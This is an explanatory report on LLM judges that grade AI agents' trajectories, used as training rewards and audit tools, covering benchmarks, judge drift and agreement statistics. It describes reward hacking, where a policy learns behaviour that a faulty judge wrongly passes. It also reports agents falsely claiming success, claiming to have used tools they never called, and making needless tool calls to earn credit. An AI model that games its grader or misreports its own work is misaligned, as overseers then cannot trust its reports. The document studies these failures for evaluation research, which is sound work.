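# LLM judges as reward sources and auditors for AI agents: agreement rates and judge drift during training

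## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward or an audit finding

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's work. Developers first used judges on single chat answers and now also use them on AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps through a browser, a phone or a set of software tools. The judge reads the record of what the agent did and returns a verdict, such as "success" or "failure". A training algorithm can use that verdict as a reward and adjust the agent to increase its reward. A person can also use it as an audit finding, meaning information about how the agent behaves. Both uses depend on how often the verdict is right, which can change while the agent trains. Much of the research on this question dates from 2026 and circulates as preprints, which are posted before peer review.

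### One task, from instruction to verdict

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) compared judges with human graders on 931 runs of Android agents. In one example, an agent is told to "Find the nearest parking lot." The agent searches Google Maps for parking and opens one of the results. At every step, the researchers' software stores a screenshot, the action, a machine-readable tree of the elements on the screen, and the agent's written reasoning. This record is called the trajectory. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges for web agents, defines a trajectory in much the same way. Its sequence alternates observations of the page with the agent's reasoning and actions, starting and ending with an observation.

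The trajectory then goes to a judge. The simplest judge that Wang and colleagues built is an ordinary language model with a prompt. The prompt starts with a few guidelines, such as to grade the outcome and not the path, and to be neither overly strict nor overly lenient. It then gives the task and the steps in order, each with its action and screenshot. The model has to answer with 1 for success or 0 for failure, a confidence level, and a reason of one or two sentences.

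Human annotators labelled the parking run a failure because the task asked for the nearest lot. Five judge methods from earlier benchmarks also graded the run, and at least four called it a success. These judges accepted any parking lot from the search results without checking whether the one on the screen was the nearest.

### How a verdict trains the agent

Reinforcement learning uses trial, error and reward to train a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many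 trials, the actions that bring reward become more probable, and the thermostat ends up heating the room when it is cold.

For a language-model agent, the policy is the model. The situation is the whole history of the interaction so far (*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 2026), and an action is a stretch of text, such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call. The reward is often a single number for the whole trajectory. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a phone agent using a judge's verdict of 1 or 0 as the reward.

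They used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Some older methods train a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies the method to whole agent trajectories. The policy makes a group of attempts (eight per task in the experiment of Wang and colleagues), each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm computes for each one

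advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from shifting these probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In an invented example, an agent makes eight attempts at the parking task. One opens the nearest lot, two open another lot, and five never reach a lot. A correct grader passes only the one that opens the nearest lot, which gets an advantage of about 2.65, while the other seven get about −0.38. A judge that overlooks the word "nearest" passes three attempts, which each get about 1.29, while the remaining five get about −0.77. The update then makes the two attempts that opened the wrong lot more probable instead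 of less, and the correct attempt gets about half the credit it should. Every action in an attempt shares the same advantage, so in those two attempts, tapping the wrong lot is reinforced as much as correctly opening Google Maps.

A judge's mistakes push the agent in a bad direction only when the judge wrongly scores some attempts in a group above others. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, apart from any effect of the penalty. A judge that wrongly passes all eight attempts therefore wastes the task but doesn't push the agent in a bad direction.

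Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on pairs of outputs instead of a numerical reward. Both outputs in a pair respond to the same prompt, and one is marked as preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most effect on the update. In the original method, human labellers choose the preferred output, but a judge can also do this. Lù and colleagues cite earlier work that builds such pairs from the runs of web agents.

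In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the preference pairs exist before training begins, so the judge grades only what an earlier model produced. Under GRPO, the judge grades new attempts at every step, including attempts by a policy that its earlier verdicts have shaped.

### Where the reward comes from

Neither algorithm depends on who or what does the grading. Where possible, developers use a program that inspects the result. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the cleanest signal, and its examples include a test suite for a coding agent and a comparison of database contents after a simulated customer-service conversation. In another task from Wang and colleagues, the agent had to create a note with a given file name and text. Judges found the name and text in the editor and passed the run, but the agent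 had never saved the note, so the file did not exist. A program that looks for the file would detect this failure.

A reward model, in the usual sense, is a neural network that developers fit to preferences. As Rafailov and colleagues describe the recipe, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, the network assigns a number to each answer, and the fitting adjusts the network until its numbers predict the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that answer 1 wins over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their numbers:

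P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers get equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If the first scores 2 points higher, it is preferred about 88% of the time. The network that produces the scores is often a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score. It is accurate only for answers like the ones it was trained on, which Rafailov and colleagues give as one reason for the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point.

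A developer can use an LLM as a judge without training it for the task, by describing in words what counts as good and asking for a verdict. Lambert attributes the popularity of LLM judges to the cost of collecting preference data, but notes that they tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on benchmarks made for reward models. The distinction between the two is blurred in practice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a preprint from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "LLM-judge" for both. They train language models on labelled examples to write out a grade from 0 to 9, which is then used as a reward in GRPO.

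A program is much harder to fool than a judge, so the main reason to use a judge is that nobody has written the program. Each task would need its own, which *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a preprint on agents that operate graphical interfaces, calls infeasible for its varied set of tasks. It uses a judge instead. Fixed rules also reject good work. Lù and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find an advertisement for a Google Pixel phone and post an offer under it. A rule may reject the run if the agent chooses a different but equally valid listing. In their data, the official rules of the web benchmarks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. For some tasks, such as creative writing, no fixed rule would work. Liu and colleagues call these domains non-verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, also assigns judges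 to tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules.

A program could in principle check the parking task, but it would need the phone's location, a current list of parking lots with their distances, and a way to tell which lot the agent had opened. A judge needs only the instruction and the trajectory, so an agent can satisfy it more easily.

The first judges were people, and they judged agents. Lambert recounts that Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people choose between segments of play by agents in Atari games, trained a reward model on the choices, and trained the agents to maximise its predictions. From 2019 on, researchers applied the method to language models. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model make some of the choices. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution in this line of work as a written rubric for the model to follow. In self-rewarding language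 models, which followed in 2024, one model both writes the answers and grades them. Model judges of agent runs date from about the same time. Lù and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by He and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues point to DigiRL, also from 2024, which used a vision-language model's verdicts as the reward for training agents to control devices.

### Rewarding an agent and auditing it

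In an audit, someone uses the judge to evaluate a set of finished trajectories and reports the results, such as the share that succeeded or a list of those that went wrong. Lù and colleagues also ask their judges whether the agent caused side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, and whether it got stuck in a loop.

In an audit, the wrong verdict on the parking run adds one false success to a count. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics…* warns that false passes inflate reported success rates and hide the fact that an agent has become worse. But the audit doesn't change the agent, which will open the wrong lot as often as before. If the same verdict is used as a reward, it makes the agent more likely to open an arbitrary lot. The next batch of attempts then contains more runs of this kind, the judge passes those as well, and the next update strengthens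 the behaviour further. This can happen without the agent knowing anything about the judge, as long as the judge makes the mistake regularly enough that one kind of behaviour keeps receiving undeserved reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward in this way without doing the intended task any better.

A judge's mistakes come under optimisation pressure when its verdicts are used as rewards, but not when they are used as audit findings that stay out of training. Audit findings do not always stay out. Lù and colleagues suggest that developers could penalise an agent during training for the side effects and loops that a judge detects, which would turn audit questions into rewards. A developer who trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best audit score applies a milder pressure, since this also selects, to some extent, for whatever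 the judge wrongly passes.

### How a judge's reliability can shift

Lambert notes that in textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is a static part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. A rule for rewarding a thermostat, for example, stays the same and stays correct whatever the thermostat learns. With an LLM judge, the rule may change or stop being correct as the agent learns. Researchers measure a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which may come from human annotators, a checking program or a simulator's true reward. Judge drift is any change in this agreement during training.

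Policy-driven drift happens when the policy starts to produce different trajectories, even though the judge's weights and prompt stay the same. In an invented example, an agent must find the nearest parking lot, and the judge passes every run that ends on the page of any parking lot. Early in training, out of 100 runs, 60 end at the nearest lot, 10 at another lot, and 30 at no lot. The judge is wrong about the 10 and agrees with a careful human on the other 90. Later, the agent has learned to reach a lot almost every time, and 50 runs end at the nearest lot, 45 at another lot, and 5 at no lot. The judge now agrees with the human on 55 runs out of 100.

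Judge-side drift occurs when the judge changes, whether through new weights, a reworded prompt or rubric, or a new version of the underlying model. The same parking run might then get a 1 in the first week of training and a 0 in the third. Developers sometimes make such changes on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes WebRL, a method for training web agents that trains its reward model on trajectories from the current policy so that the grader keeps up with the agent's current behavior. Both kinds of drift can occur in one training run, so a fall in the judge's agreement with the reference labels is not enough to identify which kind caused it.

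## How a judge labels an agent's trajectory

Two judges that use the same language model can label the same run differently if their developers show them different parts of the record or ask them different questions. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark by Lù and colleagues, tests several of these choices. It contains 1,302 runs by four language models on 351 web tasks, from shopping to updating records in office software. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs for success, side effects and loops. A second expert labelled one agent's runs on one group of tasks and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of them, so even a careful human would not match the labels perfectly. The team compared the experts' labels with those of 12 LLM judges, all using models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

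### What the judge sees

A long run can contain hundreds of screenshots, so developers often give the judge a selection or a summary. One of the older judges in AgentRewardBench reads the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and either a screenshot or a written caption of the final page. Another reads only a second model's descriptions of what changed from each page to the next. The judge that Lù and colleagues designed reads the goal, then the page address, action and reasoning for each step. It also gets the last page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

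They varied the last page for a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small model, to see how much that page matters. In the table, precision is the share of runs the judge passed that had actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed.

| Shown in addition to actions and reasoning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Final accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
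| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information can distract a judge, since the screenshot alone gave better precision than the screenshot and tree together. In the last row, a judge that never saw the final page was almost as precise as one that did, which suggests that this model based its verdicts largely on what the agent wrote about its own work.

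That account can be wrong. In one run, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that run too.

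A judge can check such claims only if it sees the pages. In *OSWORLD-PRO*, an NVIDIA preprint on agents that operate desktop computers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore send the judge the whole run in a single request. With hundreds of screenshots, a request can reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or input length.

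### From an answer to a label

In AgentRewardBench, the judge answers the experts' three questions and a fourth, about how efficiently the agent worked. It first writes out its reasoning, then puts each answer between tags with a fixed name. A program extracts the answer to the success question, "Successful" or "Unsuccessful", and uses it as the label. Other judges return a number, and the developer has to set a threshold for success. NNetNav, the judge that reads descriptions of page changes, rates runs from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as a success. A judge that compares two runs may answer "A", "B" or "tie", and the software then has to look up which run it showed as A.

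The label can be wrong even if the judge's reasoning is right. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to find a certain mathematics paper and rename its file to "answer.html". The agent read 51 papers and renamed none of them. The judge looked for the file and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge reached its output limit before stating a verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier output. In training, this run would have earned the full reward. Someone who compared only the labels would blame the judge's understanding, and might replace the model when the fault was in the parsing.

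### Passing or failing the outcome

In the simplest design, the judge gives one verdict on the whole run, usually in one request per run. Among judges of this kind in AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It recognised 83.1% of the successful runs. NNetNav had the lowest precision, at 52.5%.

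Precision also depended on the tasks. The GPT-4o judge reached 94.6% on basic office tasks and 63.0% on tasks that chain these together. Part of this gap arises because agents fail more often on the chained tasks, so the judge has more failures that it could mistake for successes.

The benchmarks' own checking programs had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but they rejected many good runs. They rejected some of these only because of wording. For example, when a task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the program accepts only the name by itself.

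Errors in either direction matter more when they affect some agents more than others, because they can then change the ranking. This happened on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of website. Experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%, but the GPT-4o judge and the checking programs both ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher. The judge put the success rates at 50.0% for the GPT-4o agent and 52.6% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent, and the programs put them at 25.6% and 29.5%.

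Outcome judges tend to pass runs that come close to the goal. In one run, an agent asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, an agent found the travel time the user wanted but reported the task as impossible. The judge noticed that the time was on the screen and passed the run. The parking example shows judges making the same kind of mistake with phone agents in 2026.

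The same judges did much worse on side effects. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree flagged 91.7% of the runs in which the experts had found side effects, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct. About 14% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flags were correct, but it missed more than half of the real cases. GPT-4o did much better on loops, where it flagged 96.9% of the real cases and 80.4% of its flags were correct. A judge can see a loop in the list of actions, but to recognise a side effect it has to know which actions the task required.

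It is hard to tell from later benchmarks how much outcome judges have improved, because the tasks differ. Shi and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When judges had only the record of the run, GPT-5 scored 61.0 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1. GPT-4o, an older model, had reached 75.9 in AgentRewardBench. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks where the record alone may not show whether the agent succeeded, and a newer model can't make up for missing evidence, so these scores don't mean that judges haven't improved.

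### Grading each step

An outcome judge gives a 0 both to an agent that fails immediately and to one that fails just before the end. OSWorld-Pro divides each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. A language model proposes the subgoals and people correct them. For each step, the judge records which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress towards it, and whether the step completes it. The developer can give the run partial credit by counting the completed subgoals.

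Step-by-step grading also shows what an agent does before it reaches its result. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. An outcome judge would have passed the run without mentioning those steps.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges against human labels for the steps of runs on 305 tasks, which took 5 to 20 hours per task to produce. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases. A second human who labelled the runs independently matched the first in 95.6%. These figures are much better than those in AgentRewardBench, but the judge was much newer, it was given every screenshot, and the question was narrower. A judge is less likely to miss a detail when deciding whether the agent has opened a file than when deciding whether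 it did what the user asked.

The judge did less well on the questions about the agent's route. Wang and colleagues score these with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The judge scored 74.7 on progress, compared with 94.1 for the second human, and 61.9 on feasibility, compared with 91.6. These figures leave out some difficult steps, because the team scored feasibility only where the judge had identified the right subgoal, and progress only where it had also judged feasibility correctly.

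A step judge is typically too optimistic about what the agent can still achieve. Human labellers marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5.1%. Reasoning made this worse, as the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible with reasoning switched off. Some of the errors may come from the questions. Nobody can say whether a menu option exists until someone has opened every submenu, and if an agent adds a feature but introduces a bug, a judge can defend either answer on progress. The human labellers also agreed less on feasibility and progress than on the other questions.

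At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $250 for the whole set, or roughly 82 cents per task. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about 5 cents per task. It correctly judged whether a subgoal was complete for 91.2% of subgoals, but its score on progress was only 52.8. At these prices, grading eight attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $650 with Sol and $40 with Luna, and training repeats this grading at every update. A developer who wants only partial credit for subgoals could use Luna. A developer who wants to reward individual steps would need Sol, and the rewards would still include many of its mistakes about progress.

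### Choosing the better of two runs

A pairwise judge reads two runs of the same task and picks the better one. This produces the preference pairs that DPO needs for training, and it separates two failed runs when one is less bad. Each request has to include both trajectories, and developers often send it twice with the order reversed, because some judges favour the run in a particular position. Comparing every pair among eight attempts takes 28 requests, or 56 with both orders, while an outcome judge needs eight.

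Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, present Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 such pairs. The agents in it work through text and software tools, without screenshots. Some pairs test whether the agent refuses harmful requests, and others test planning, recovery from errors, or what the agent does when its tools are no help. The team did not ask people to label all the pairs. Language models did most of the work, in several stages:

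1. Various models attempt each task. The team also damages some runs on purpose, so that there are enough plausible failures.
2. Three judge models score each run from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and the median becomes the run's score. None of the judges belongs to the set of models that produced the runs, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own work.
3. If the three scores differ by two points or more, if the judges disagree about a serious fault, or if candidates tie, the case goes to a further review. The team discards it if it is still unclear.
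4. A high-scoring run and a lower-scoring one form a pair. Some pairs differ by only one point, so that the benchmark includes near misses.
5. A separate judge compares the two runs directly. The pair stays in the benchmark only if this judge prefers the same run as the scores do.

Two people then independently chose the better run in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.71 for planning, 0.75 for error recovery, 0.81 for unhelpful tools and 0.86 for refusals. These high values show that people can answer the question consistently, but they do not measure how often the panel of judges chose the same run as the people.

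The two people also saw only pairs that had passed the filter. Discarding unclear cases gives a benchmark cleaner labels, but removes many of the cases that are hardest to judge. For example, a judge that picks the better run in 90% of clear pairs and 60% of unclear ones would get 81 out of 100 pairs right if 30 were unclear. If the benchmark dropped those 30, the same judge would score 90%. A judge that supplies rewards has to judge the unclear pairs as well, unless the developer also leaves them out of training. The filter also can't catch a mistake that all the judges make, because their labels still agree.

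Even after the filtering, the best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the right run in only 70.0% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. No model was best on every type of task. GPT-5 was best on refusals, with 84.8%, but got only 45.8% on the hardest planning conversations, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell steeply as inputs got longer, and several judges did worse than chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a pairwise judge has to read two full runs at once. The accuracy of ordinary reward models, which score one run at a time, fell more gradually.

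The most worrying failure for training is what Wang and colleagues call effort bias. When tools were no use for a task, judges often preferred an agent that called them anyway over one that answered directly. Judges also tended to give credit for retrying after an error, even if the agent only repeated the failed call. The researchers describe these patterns from reading examples and give no rates. An agent trained on such preferences could learn to make pointless tool calls.

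### Damaging a correct run on purpose

A developer can test a judge for a suspected weakness by taking a correct run and damaging a copy of it in one known way. The original is the better of the two, so no human has to label the pair. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies this method to agent runs with nine kinds of damage.

In one of KC's examples, a user asks about the current weather in Paris, and the agent calls a weather tool with the city set to "Paris". One kind of damage changes an argument like this, for instance by reversing it to "siraP". Another inserts a call to a tool that does not exist. A third repeats steps, which makes the run longer but no better. The judge compares each damaged run with the original, in both orders.

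Each kind of damage tests for a separate weakness. If the judge often prefers the padded run, it is biased towards length. If it often prefers the run with the invented tool, it doesn't check calls against the list of tools the agent had. If it often prefers the run with a changed or missing argument, it is probably judging the general plan and skipping the details. KC warns that a judge that is reliable on ordinary text may still choose the smoother-sounding run even when its arguments are wrong.

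KC's preprint defines these measures for agents but reports rates only for written answers, all from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of English comparisons, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili ones, and 25% of Hindi ones. Each rate comes from 40 comparisons made from only ten original answers, so the English rate represents three mistakes and the Hindi rate ten.

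For agent runs, the nearest measurements come from Plan-RewardBench. In its pairs about unhelpful tools, the most common fault in the worse run is a related one, in which the agent claims to have used a tool it never called. The best judge got 75.6% of these pairs right, and the other general-purpose models got between 50% and 70%. Some of the worse runs have different faults, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often judges miss invented tool use.

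Damaged runs are also easier to judge than many real failures. KC uses kinds of damage that clearly make a run worse and leaves out subtler errors. A changed argument is in an otherwise correct run, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task may explain everything it does consistently and convincingly. A judge that does well on damaged runs may therefore still miss the agent's own mistakes, though one that fails on them is probably unreliable.

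### A judge that gathers its own evidence

All the judges described so far depend on the record. For the unsaved note, a judge with access to the phone could have looked for the file. In this design, known as agent-as-a-judge, the judge has tools and decides what to check.

AJ-Bench uses 516 agent runs to test judges that have tools. The runs cover web searches, work with files and databases, and edits to office documents. For all but the web searches, Shi and colleagues first recreate the state in which the agent left the environment, by repeating its recorded actions in a fresh copy. The judge can then open files, query the database or inspect the document. For web searches, it browses the live web. In one case, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools replied that it could not confirm the date, while a judge with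 a browser found 19 September 2025 on the report's page and rejected the answer.

Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools at 75.1, but GPT-5 mini did not. A judge that passed every run would score 67 on a set in which half the runs succeeded, so these scores are less impressive than they may look. Tools also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse at judging work with files, lowering its score from 69.8 to 62.7.

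Some of the gain came from accepting more good runs rather than catching more bad ones. On the file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected 30.5% of successful runs without tools and 8.6% with them, but it passed about half of the failed runs either way. As a source of rewards, the judge with tools would credit good work more reliably but still reinforce many failures.

This kind of judge mostly makes errors after it has gathered evidence with its tools. In an analysis of DeepSeek-V3.2's mistakes, failure to use the tools explained at most 22% in any category of task. Misreading what the tools returned explained between 40% and 67%, and in most of the rest the judge drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For example, one task required the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files,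 found the remaining copies, and recognized that a strict reading of the task didn't allow them. It still passed the run, calling the agent's interpretation "defensible".

Shi and colleagues say their judge costs substantially more than an ordinary one, though they give no figure, and budget limits kept their main comparison to two models. Each run on an office document also needed its own cloud computer. Scores rose as they raised the limit on the judge's turns from 1 to 32. The method also requires an environment that can be restored, so the team left out searches about prices and travel, where pages change too quickly, and office tasks whose final state differed between replays. A developer who trains agents in a simulator or sandbox can usually save the final state for the judge, but when an agent has acted on live websites, the page the judge needs may have changed by the time the judge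 opens it.

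## What agreement statistics measure

The agreement rate is how often a judge's verdicts match the reference labels. It depends on the judge, but also on the share of runs that succeeded, who supplied the labels, and how many runs the comparison covered. As a result, a useless judge can have a higher agreement rate with people than a good one, for example 90% compared with 75%.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests agents that use software tools to carry out requests involving pictures, such as scheduling an event from a photo of a poster. A language model plays the user. The agent judge decides whether the agent did the task correctly, and the user judge decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly, for instance whether it sent the right pictures and followed its script. Both judges run on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the team compared their verdicts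 with human labels on the same 100 trajectories.

### Four counts

Each verdict is either a pass or a fail, and so is each human label, which gives four combinations:

| | User judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes, judge passes (true positives, TP) | 73 | 32 |
| Human passes, judge fails (false negatives, FN) | 17 | 12 |
| Human fails, judge passes (false positives, FP) | 6 | 2 |
| Human fails, judge fails (true negatives, TN) | 4 | 54 |

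The usual statistics can all be calculated from these counts. In the next table, the agreement rates and kappas for the two real judges are the published values, and the other figures are calculated from the counts. The last column is for an imaginary judge that passes everything, compared with the labels for the simulated users.

| Statistic | Formula | User judge | Agent judge | Always "pass" |
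|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (TP + TN) / all | 77% | 86% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 92.4% | 94.1% | 90% |
| True-positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 81.1% | 72.7% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 60.0% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Discrimination | true-positive rate − false-positive rate | 21.1 points | 69.2 points | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.142 | 0.709 | 0 |

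The human annotator passed 90 of the 100 simulated users, so a program that always printed "pass" would have agreed with the annotator more often than the user judge did. Precision is also misleading here. The user judge's 92.4% is close to the agent judge's 94.1%, but passing every user would have given 90%. The false-positive rate shows the problem, since the user judge passed six of the ten users that the annotator failed.

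Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the 77% agreement comes mostly from the common label. They still consider the simulated user reliable because it seldom fails and because the ranking of agents hardly changes when they leave out the runs in which it failed. But they use the user judge to identify those runs, and in the sample, only 4 of the 21 simulated users it rejected had failed. The check therefore probably removes mostly runs in which the user worked properly and keeps most of those in which it failed.

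### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, if each used its labels as often as it actually did but assigned them at random. The annotator passed 90% of the simulated users and the judge passed 79%. By chance, both would pass the same user in 0.90 × 0.79 = 71.1% of cases and both would fail the same one in 0.10 × 0.21 = 2.1%, which makes 73.2% in total. The observed 77% is only slightly better:

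kappa = (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) = 0.142.

The judge's agreement is about 14% of the way from chance to perfect. For the judge that always passes, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is zero. The labels for the agents are more balanced, with 44 passes and 56 failures. Chance agreement is only 51.9%, so observed agreement of 86% gives a kappa of 0.709. Ma and colleagues call this value substantial, whereas *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that make models fail, calls anything from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. These terms are conventions and don't show whether a judge is good enough for a particular use.

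Kappa also changes with the share of runs that succeeded. Suppose the agent judge graded a set in which 90% of the runs had succeeded, and still accepted 72.7% of the good runs and 3.6% of the bad ones. Its kappa would fall to 0.33 and its agreement to 75%, below the user judge's 77%, even though the agent judge is much better at telling good runs from bad. *AdversaBench* cites Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), who described how kappa can drop sharply when one label dominates, even though the raters agree on most items.

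Researchers sometimes use this paradox to explain away a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations by coding agents, reports that Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 for violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. That may be right, but a judge that misses every violation would get similar values. If a human flags 2 runs out of 100 and the judge flags 2 different ones, they agree on 96% of the runs and kappa is −0.02. Kappa describes this judge better than the agreement rate does, because the judge found neither violation. With so few cases, no statistic can show whether the judge was bad or unlucky, which makes rare behaviour hard to audit.

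Replacing kappa doesn't solve this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets, and reports the agreement rate alongside two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the judge that always says "pass" would score 0.80. Such a statistic can't show that a judge recognises failures, although it can show that annotators rarely disagree.

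Agreement can exceed kappa for reasons other than the correction for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chat answers that people have labelled as A better, B better or a tie. Agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an agreement rate of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement, which it puts at about one third for three balanced labels. But at that level, an agreement rate of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because the agreement rate leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and the remaining pairs are easier to judge.

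### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination does not depend on how many runs succeeded, as long as the judge's true- and false-positive rates stay the same. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges and call it by its older name, Youden's J. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad runs that the judge labels correctly, is the same measure on a different scale.

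Their argument starts from what a judge reports about an agent. If a share x of the agent's runs succeed, then

reported success rate = true-positive rate × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x).

If a second agent has a different success rate, it follows that

reported difference = discrimination × true difference.

If two agents' true success rates differ by 10 points, a judge with the agent judge's discrimination would report a difference of 6.9 points, and one with the user judge's discrimination would report 2.1 points. A judge with no discrimination would give every agent the same success rate, apart from noise.

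Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which a developer chose among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for agreement rate and 61.7% for F1. F1 ignores true negatives, which here are failures that the judge correctly rejects. The simulated judges had true- and false-positive rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many were much worse than any judge a developer would consider, and the percentages may not carry over to real choices.

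The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents. If so, a judge with positive discrimination can shrink the difference between the agents but cannot reverse it. The GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench reversed the order of two agents on WebArena, so its error rates must have differed between their runs. Policy-driven drift can also change these rates, so discrimination measured before training may not hold later.

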